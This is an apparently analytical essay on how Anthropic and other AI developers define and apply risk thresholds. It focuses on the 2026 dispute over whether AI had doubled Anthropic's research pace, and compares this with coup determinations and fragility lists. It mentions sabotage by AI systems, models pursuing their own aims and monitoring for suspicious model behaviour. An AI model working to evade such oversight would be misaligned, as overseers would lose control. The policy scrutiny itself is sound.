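Models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the search for better methods. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, with training compute and efficiency each contributing a threefold gain. Doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. If training compute still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3, so researchers must make three years of normal efficiency gains in one.

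Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case tripling the rate at which researchers find better methods takes nine times as much labour. Combining this assumption with Anthropic's example gives a simple formula for the overall pace, where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour:

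Pace relative to baseline = (1 + √L) / 2

| Increase in researchers' labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

Twice the output per researcher would speed up progress by only about a fifth. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take four to nine times the labour, a range that allows for some uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because researchers who move faster use up the easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work than the last.

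People often mean different things when they quote figures about Anthropic's productivity. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so the increase is well below eightfold, but it was more than twofold in every economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

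In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. If that were true, the formula would put the pace of progress at 2.2 times the baseline, before accounting for harder ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR already distrusted such self-assessments.

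### From August to November

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August that covered its models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude by then wrote a "large majority" of the code in the company's products. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from causes other than AI, though it thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

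METR read a private version of the same report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures for one leading indicator and got a speed-up of 1.97, which over a year falls short of 2 by about eleven days of normal progress.

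On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It also thought the public report had understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

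Thinking that Anthropic probably hadn't crossed the threshold is a weak reason for doing nothing. Suppose the researchers thought there was a 40 percent chance that it had. Under the cost-ratio rule, the company should still have responded if missing a real crossing was more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which suggests that the ratio is considerably higher.

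On the same day, METR published a separate estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The data included test scores for unreleased models, but the team did not try those models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

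AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because the threshold refers to AI's "aggregate capabilities", and a model can improve quickly at problems with a checkable answer but more slowly at deciding which problem to work on. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update of 20 November based on public models.

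Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her reasons were that the pace had roughly doubled and that METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

At the same time, Anthropic was changing its own account in documents for a planned stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing its tests of the model), it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It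 based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction. But they expose a gap in the rule. Scholars of state failure decide in advance whether they are classifying countries, years or episodes, whereas Anthropic was applying one threshold both to individual models and to the company as a whole.

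Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy describes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. When it announced the determination, it was still "evaluating the implications".

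### A calculation from published scores

Most of the evidence behind these verdicts is private, but Anterola and colleagues had already shown in July how an outsider could check whether the pace had doubled. They used scores that Anthropic published in April for Claude Mythos Preview.

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as V-Dem estimates countries' positions and experts' cut-offs, so it can rate a model that has taken only some of the tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

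Anterola and colleagues first needed a normal rate of progress. Claude 3 Opus scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 when it came out 357 days later. That is 16 points in just under a year, or 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161 on 7 April 2026. How fast that was depends on which earlier model it is compared with:

| Earlier model | Score | Days before Mythos Preview | Points gained per year | Multiple of the normal rate |
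|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 138 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

The figures in the first two rows are Anterola and colleagues' own. They prefer 2.66 because their proposed rule requires a gap of at least three months, and Opus 4.6 was too recent. Both figures are above Anthropic's twofold threshold but below the common fivefold threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, so they concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed theirs.

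The third row applies the same method to a period of about thirteen months, the closest to a full year that these scores allow. By that measure, progress at Anthropic was only about a quarter faster than normal. The same scores and baseline can therefore put the company well above or well below its threshold, depending on the period measured.

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong. If all four scores behind the figure of 2.66 were off by one point, the true figure could be as low as 2.07 or as high as 3.43. Errors of this size matter less here than the choice of comparison model.

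METR had more models to work with, including unreleased ones. It compared the trends before and after October 2025 and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

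The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. METR's overall judgement that the pace had about doubled also rested on evidence it could not publish.

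### Faster than what, and for how long

Some of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR measured normal progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anterola and colleagues ended their baseline in February 2025. Up to version 3.0, Anthropic's policy referred to the period from 2018 to 2024.

The baseline's end date matters because Anthropic's progress slowed in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, when its best score in Anterola and colleagues' data rose by only seven points. If the baseline ran up to Opus 4.5, the normal rate would drop from 16.4 to 13.3 points a year, and Mythos Preview's multiple would rise from 2.66 to 3.27 without any change in the model. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

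Anthropic's current wording partly deals with this, because a company that must beat its *fastest* extended progress cannot choose a slow period for comparison. But it is unclear whether progress at other companies counts. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score in the industry began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By that measure, the industry had almost doubled its earlier pace well before the current dispute.

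Anthropic's policy compares its current pace with both its historical pace and the pace it would expect without AI, and the two comparisons can give different answers. METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and other causes explain the remaining fifth of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace expected without AI (2 divided by 1.2). If AI's share of the increase stayed the same, the company would have to move about 2.7 times as fast as before to double that pace as well. METR does not make this calculation, and its estimates are too rough to settle the matter, but the difference between 1.7 and 2 is larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2 that attracted so much attention.

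The length of the window matters just as much. The definition of doubling refers to a year, which could mean that the faster pace has to last a year, as Anterola and colleagues interpret it, or could only express the rate. Suppose that Anthropic's pace rose to 1.97 times normal in mid-October 2025 and stayed there. By 15 July 2026, the average over the previous twelve months would have been about 1.7, because the pace rose only after the first three months. Anthropic could hardly have crossed the threshold by July under the stricter reading, but would have been about at the threshold under the looser one.

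Over a short window, a one-time jump can also look like a trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This seemed to fit the data quite well. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a jump alone, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and a lasting change. The larger the jump's share of the gain, the less reason there is to expect similar gains to continue.

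A clearer rule would have settled most of the dispute. Anthropic could have specified the start and end of the baseline, the models that count and the minimum length of the faster period, as Anterola and colleagues do in their proposal. Everyone would then have been estimating the same quantity, though they might still not have known whether it was above or below 2. METR's interval extends well above and below 2, so under a review band like the Task Force's, the case would have gone to individual judgement.

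### What caused the speed-up

The policy counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, and here the commentators disagreed about facts.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had since become the main cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

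In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not AI assistance, in a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If that was right, an index score of 2.66 times the normal rate would still not have crossed the threshold, because AI would not have caused the speed-up.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, which is that the company may have gone through the same change as OpenAI a year later. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models and the large-scale reinforcement learning behind them. Anthropic showed no such acceleration that year, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, an increase about as large as OpenAI's. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to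 AI coding assistants, because they were not yet good enough.

METR's finding about compute does not refute this, since a company can change its training methods without buying chips any faster. A better reply is that METR agrees that AI was not the main cause at first, and mostly wants to explain why the faster pace has lasted. Cotra argues that researchers need more and more help just to keep up that pace, because the remaining ideas get harder. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024 without much help from AI agents. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed reasons for thinking that Anthropic's case is different.

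A rule could have specified how much of the speed-up AI must account for, or dropped the requirement that AI be the cause, though no wording could have settled what the cause was. Anterola and colleagues see a case for dropping the requirement, because faster progress gives society less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons whatever the cause. But the threshold would then cover any speed-up, including one that came from buying a great many chips.

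The condition about further acceleration also depends on causes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a possible loop in which better models do more research, and the extra research produces better models. The question is whether each turn of the loop gives a bigger push than the last, even without more computing power. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, which is a weaker claim than saying acceleration is likely.

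### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's determination of 10 November avoided many of these problems because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. This makes sense because a test score measures a finished model, and so reflects research done months earlier. By the time a new model's score reveals a faster pace, the model is already available to speed up the next round of research. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own threshold has this lag.

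The estimates also rose as newer models entered the data. In a system card from about late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a later card gave about 1.7, and that METR reached 1.9 when it included the unreleased models. A company that waited for a clear estimate above 2 might have got one only well after it passed the threshold.

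But "expect" is at least as vague as "significant" or "meaningful". It could mean that a doubling is more likely than not, or only that it is likely enough to plan for. It also has no time limit, so a company that thinks AI will eventually automate research could say at almost any time that it expects a doubling. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

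A better rule would have required the company to state a probability, a date and a measure, such as a 60 percent chance that its index would rise by a certain number of points by the following June. People could still have disagreed with the forecast, but they could have checked later whether it came true. Without these details, no one can test a forecast, so it gives them no reason to trust the next one.

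### Evidence that outsiders could not see

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report described the same models, but a reader would have drawn different conclusions from them. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.2 as well as 1.97, and readers could not have learned from it that Anthropic thought the figure might already be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

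Even people who followed the subject closely were surprised in November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's assessment changed some of their minds, but they had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic had used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models, which Anthropic had partly based its determination on. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

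Clearer wording would not have given outsiders this evidence, and even people with access to it disagreed. But the policy could have required Anthropic to publish its central estimate and range, though not the underlying data. Readers would then have learned in August that the company was close to the threshold, almost three months before METR told them.

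## Who applies a threshold and who may change it

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research under a rule that it had written itself and last amended four months earlier. Scholars of state failure also write and apply their own rules, but changing a country's code has little effect on the country. Some other political classifications do trigger action, and the people who make them may lose a lot depending on the result.

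### The coup that the US government did not name

Since the 1980s, the annual law that funds American foreign aid has barred most aid to a government that takes power in a military coup. The version in force in 2013 applied when a coup or military decree removed a "duly elected head of government", including any coup in which the military played "a decisive role". Aid could resume once a democratically elected government took office. The clause gave the president no power to waive it.

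On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed and detained Mohamed Morsi, who had won a presidential election the year before. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for US military aid to Egypt, thought the law clearly required cutting it off. That would have stopped about $1.3 billion a year to one of Washington's most important partners in the region.

The Obama administration avoided the question. In late July it concluded that the law did not require a formal determination, and a State Department spokesperson said making one was not in the national interest. Most of the aid continued. In October, after Egyptian security forces had killed hundreds of protesters, the administration held back some aircraft, tank kits and missiles, and $260 million in cash. This was a policy choice it could reverse, and by 2015 it had released the weapons. In January 2014 Congress passed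 a law that let aid to Egypt continue despite the coup clause, subject to other conditions.

This happened because nobody had to apply the rule by a particular date, and aid continued until somebody did. Better evidence would not have changed the outcome, since everyone had watched the army remove the president, and the rule's wording was not especially vague.

The American government has been quicker to call a military takeover a coup when less was at stake. In 2021 it did so the day after Myanmar's army seized power, when little American aid was going to Myanmar's government. In 2023 it took about eleven weeks to do so in Niger, where the United States had about a thousand troops and a drone base. Two cases prove little, and by the time of the Niger decision Congress had changed the law so that the secretary of state could waive the aid cut-off for individual programmes.

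When an AI company is slow to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the effect depends on what it does in the meantime. In 2025 Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was well short of the threshold, so indecision led to more caution. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it may analyse a crossing in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards in place. That is reasonable if the safeguards are as strong as a crossing would require. If they are weaker, the company saves money by leaving the question open, much as the Obama administration avoided a quarrel with Egypt by not deciding.

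### The World Bank's list of fragile states

The World Bank allows itself less discretion to withhold a judgment, because each year it publishes a list of fragile and conflict-affected countries, based partly on a score with a fixed cut-off. Its staff rate each country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6 on sixteen criteria, such as budget management and property rights. For the list, the Bank averages its own score with that of the regional development bank, where there is one.

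The criteria changed substantially in 2019:

| Ground for listing | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and institutions score | 3.2 or less | Below 3.0 |
| International missions | A UN or regional peacekeeping, political or peacebuilding mission in the past three years | A UN peacekeeping operation |
| Refugees | Not counted | At least 2,000 people per 100,000 have fled abroad |
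| Conflict deaths | Not counted | Counted in total and relative to population |

Nigeria shows how much the criteria matter. It was not on the World Bank's list in 2014 and 2015, when its war with the Islamist group Boko Haram was deadliest, because its score was too high and it had no qualifying mission. It joined the list once the Bank began counting conflict deaths, although by then the war was killing fewer people. Tuvalu, which was at peace, had been on the list for years because of its weak institutions.

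The Bank uses the list to direct staff and expertise to fragile countries and to track how much it spends there. Being listed does not entitle a government to a fixed sum. The largest extra allocations from IDA, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, have their own eligibility tests, and one of these allocations can add as much as 75 percent to a country's normal allocation.

The Bank's staff have a stake in the scores because they work with the governments they rate, but the incentives conflict. A higher score increases a country's normal allocation from IDA, while a lower one can put the country on the list, which brings attention but also an unwelcome label. The direction of any bias is therefore harder to predict than it was with Egypt.

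Confidentiality has also affected the list, because the Bank does not publish scores for countries too rich for IDA and so does not list them for low scores. A middle-income country with very weak institutions could get onto the old list only through an international mission. Similarly, if an AI company kept its test results secret, outsiders might have only indirect signs that a model was dangerous.

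A fixed cut-off gives whoever applies it less influence over the final verdict, but they can still influence the scores and choose what to measure. For example, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of company policies, xAI's August 2025 policy set a limit that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Checking a score against that limit takes no judgment, but the questions were in an internal test, so the company could have made the limit easier to meet by changing them.

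### Who decides inside the companies

At each of the three leading companies, insiders decide how to apply the thresholds. The table is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been revising their frameworks since then.

| Company | Who assesses the model | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
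|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Staff, reviewed by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board's safety committee; the board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts | "Appropriate" corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is applied |

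Google DeepMind's wording is the least specific, since it gives examples of bodies that may approve a response without saying which of them must.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes its process in the most detail. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a risk report on the company's models and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They must promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. Between reports, the officer makes the final decision for updates about a single model, according to the Opus 4.8 system card.

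The board and the Trust normally receive the decision after it has been made. They must approve it in advance only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. An extra check is sensible here because almost any company that is behind a competitor can make that argument, and if every company accepted it, none would have to stop.

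The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can take a complaint to someone else, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Even so, the same person helps write, interpret and apply the policy.

This is not unusual in political science. Monty Marshall helped write the Task Force's codebook, directed the updates to its list and ran the Polity project, which supplied many of the scores. But an AI developer may have to delay a product if it finds that a threshold has been crossed, and Marshall faced no such consequence when a country was judged to have failed.

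### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside review can compensate for some of this, if the reviewers see the evidence and can publish what they think of it.

Anthropic began with voluntary trials. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a report on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims, along with an internal review and a review by METR. They described the exercise as practice for obligations that might apply later.

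When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it saw considerably more than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

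METR (2026) recommends reading its original review rather than the update, which took Anthropic's expected corrections into account. If only the update existed, readers would see a better report and a milder review, but would not know how many of the errors the company had missed.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not. Its policy sets stricter terms for a full external review. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may publish anything else, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They can therefore report that a model is dangerous, even if they have to withhold some of the evidence, whereas a company with a veto can suppress that conclusion.

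In a full review, Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers are supposed to say whether the cuts in the public version are justified and whether any affect a disagreement with the company. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust approves the reviewers.

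Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met. A finding by the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust is enough to meet the second.

The November determination makes the first condition harder to apply. Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, but the duty to commission a review depends on a particular model. A company could therefore say it had met the threshold while maintaining that none of its existing models required a review.

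Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review even if these conditions are not met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August report. METR did later review parts of that report.

Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR's reviews of the February and August reports came out more than two months after the reports. Anthropic's policy is to ask reviewers to comment within 30 days, and the company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Until then, an outside review mostly shows the public whether a past decision was sound.

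Employees are another check. Anthropic used to share the complete risk report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July it has had to share it with at least 200 people, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, but fewer people are now able to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

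### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 leaves decisions about thresholds to large developers but requires them to explain those decisions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers how it sets thresholds, how it decides whether a model has reached them and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

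The law does not require an outside audit. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company would be hard to punish for interpreting its own vague threshold leniently, but it could be punished for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

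California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement may not apply to changes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company covers California's requirements in separate documents.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further on what thresholds must contain. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, companies that sign must set clear and measurable thresholds for each serious risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The 2025 thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to fall short of that standard. The institute describes most of them as qualitative, and finds no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular test results.

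The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a suitable evaluator but cannot find one. Companies report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question their reasoning, and the Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law. The company still first decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it has to defend that decision to somebody who does not share in its profits. Neither METR's voluntary reviews nor the American coup clause could ensure this.

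### How the Task Force changed its list

Whoever controls a rule's wording can change a verdict without touching the evidence. Political scientists do this regularly, and usually for good reasons.

The Task Force drew up its list of state failures in 1994 and reviewed it every year, then twice a year from late 1999. In January 2001 it finished a major revision of the coding rules and the data. Marshall and colleagues write that this "substantially altered" which events were listed and how coders recorded them. In April 2009 they reworded the passage on the collapse of central authority to make it clearer. They also stopped listing some conflicts as both ethnic and revolutionary wars and now list each only under its more prevalent type. The double listing had confused users and risked counting the same war twice.

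A historian who improves a rule can apply it to every case since 1955, so that failures in 1960 and 2010 are judged by the same standard. But studies based on the old list may no longer hold, and researchers have to run them again to find out. The codebook is little help with this, because it gives the dates of the revisions but not the countries they added or removed, or the old wording of the rule on collapse.

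Anthropic documents its changes better than the Task Force does. It publishes its old policies, marked-up comparisons between versions, and a log of its reasons. But Anthropic has much more at stake than the Task Force.

### The upper biological threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for the most serious biological and chemical weapons several times. In March 2025, the question was whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By April 2026 the threshold covered other groups too, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows, and on 26 May the company changed it again:

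| | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| What the help leads to | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, from start to finish |
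| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic said it had revised the threshold to more closely match the danger it was worried about. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it instead called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments for clearing models would work under either wording.

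In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of that system card, Mowshowitz rejected the second description. He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, because a model can now cross it only by replacing a top specialist. He doubted that the lack of such a person is the only real barrier. A well-funded state might manage with a group of second-tier virologists, and a model might help them without doing the whole job.

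He is right about how much help is required. Anthropic writes in the same system card that Opus 4.8 may save even experts substantial time, and that Anthropic is unsure how much the model could speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. A literal reader could argue that saving an expert-backed team a lot of time is "significant" help, which would put the model at least close to the April threshold. But the same evidence falls well short of showing that the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

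But the new threshold is easier to cross in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do about as much harm as Covid-19, while the old one covered only those that could do far more. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The fixed comparison with 2023 is also an improvement, since it prevents the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

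Anthropic's claim that its verdicts would have been the same is difficult to check, because it has hardly tested the new wording. It cleared Claude Mythos Preview under the April threshold, citing the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. It then cleared Opus 4.8 under the May threshold, mainly because Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert trials.

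In a task on RNA sequences, Opus 4.8 was better than any earlier Claude model and at least 90 percent of the human participants at predicting how well sequences would function, but it was worse than Mythos Preview at designing new ones. These results do not suggest that Opus 4.8 could replace a specialist, but they do mean that the first verdict under the new rule depended largely on an earlier one made under the old rule.

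### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one. From October 2024, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability it needed to investigate and that might require stronger safeguards, but it did not decide what level would be dangerous. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Version 3.1 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research.

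Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability. The company therefore made one of its most costly safety decisions outside its main safety policy. The policy allows such decisions, and in April Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development or release even when no rule requires it to.

Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself to belong in the policy, but thinks a company has to deal with the risk in practice. Anthropic did, arguably more cautiously than a threshold would have required. But outsiders lost a way to check the next decision, because if Anthropic releases a model that is equally good at hacking, nobody can point to a rule it has broken.

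### Whether a company should keep a rule it thinks is wrong

Mowshowitz has stopped reading these policies literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

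He still objects to the practice, and wants companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing should not count, "because that is what commitments are for". A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule does not fit, and some of them will sound convincing. Commitments have no effect if the company keeps only those it still agrees with when the time comes.

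In the same passage, Mowshowitz gives the main argument on the other side. A company that could never loosen a rule would have to avoid strict rules, because it writes them before it knows much about the risk. Anthropic's first policy, for example, treated an early level of autonomous ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, but a year later the company concluded that models at that level did not need them. Keeping that rule would have taken effort away from more serious risks. He therefore accepts that companies may relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

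*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, takes a more lenient view of the February rewrite, in which Anthropic withdrew its promise to meet some of its safety standards even if competitors did not. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But it also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

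The coup clause partly supports each side. No exceptions were available in 2013, and the administration avoided applying the rule at all, as one would expect with a rule that is too rigid. But the later exception for Egypt came from Congress, which had written the rule, and not from the administration, which had wanted to avoid it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This provides some separation, though the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

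Anthropic has changed its rules shortly before important decisions at least twice. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its stronger security standard, removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

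On 8 July 2026, Anthropic made the threshold for automated research harder to meet, a week before the cut-off date for a risk report in which it privately estimated the speed-up at just below 2. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that it did not think AI should count as meeting it by only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The log does not record whether the April wording would have led to a different result. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the stricter threshold.

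## How to write a threshold that handles borderline cases

A well-written rule can reduce the number of cases that depend on a lucky test result or a vague word, though it cannot make a company comply. Scholars of state failure have used four designs: a single cut-off, a cut-off with a review band, a graded scale, and separate scores for different functions of the state. They were not writing about AI, so the comparisons with company policies here are inferences.

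To compare the designs, suppose a model makes 100 attempts to take over simulated company networks, and 25 or more successes count as dangerous.

### A single cut-off

A single cut-off of 25 successes requires no safeguards for a model with 24 and all of them for a model with 25. This rule is easy to apply and check, and it prevents anyone from arguing away an unwelcome result. The closest AI example is xAI's August 2025 limit on how many restricted questions its model may answer.

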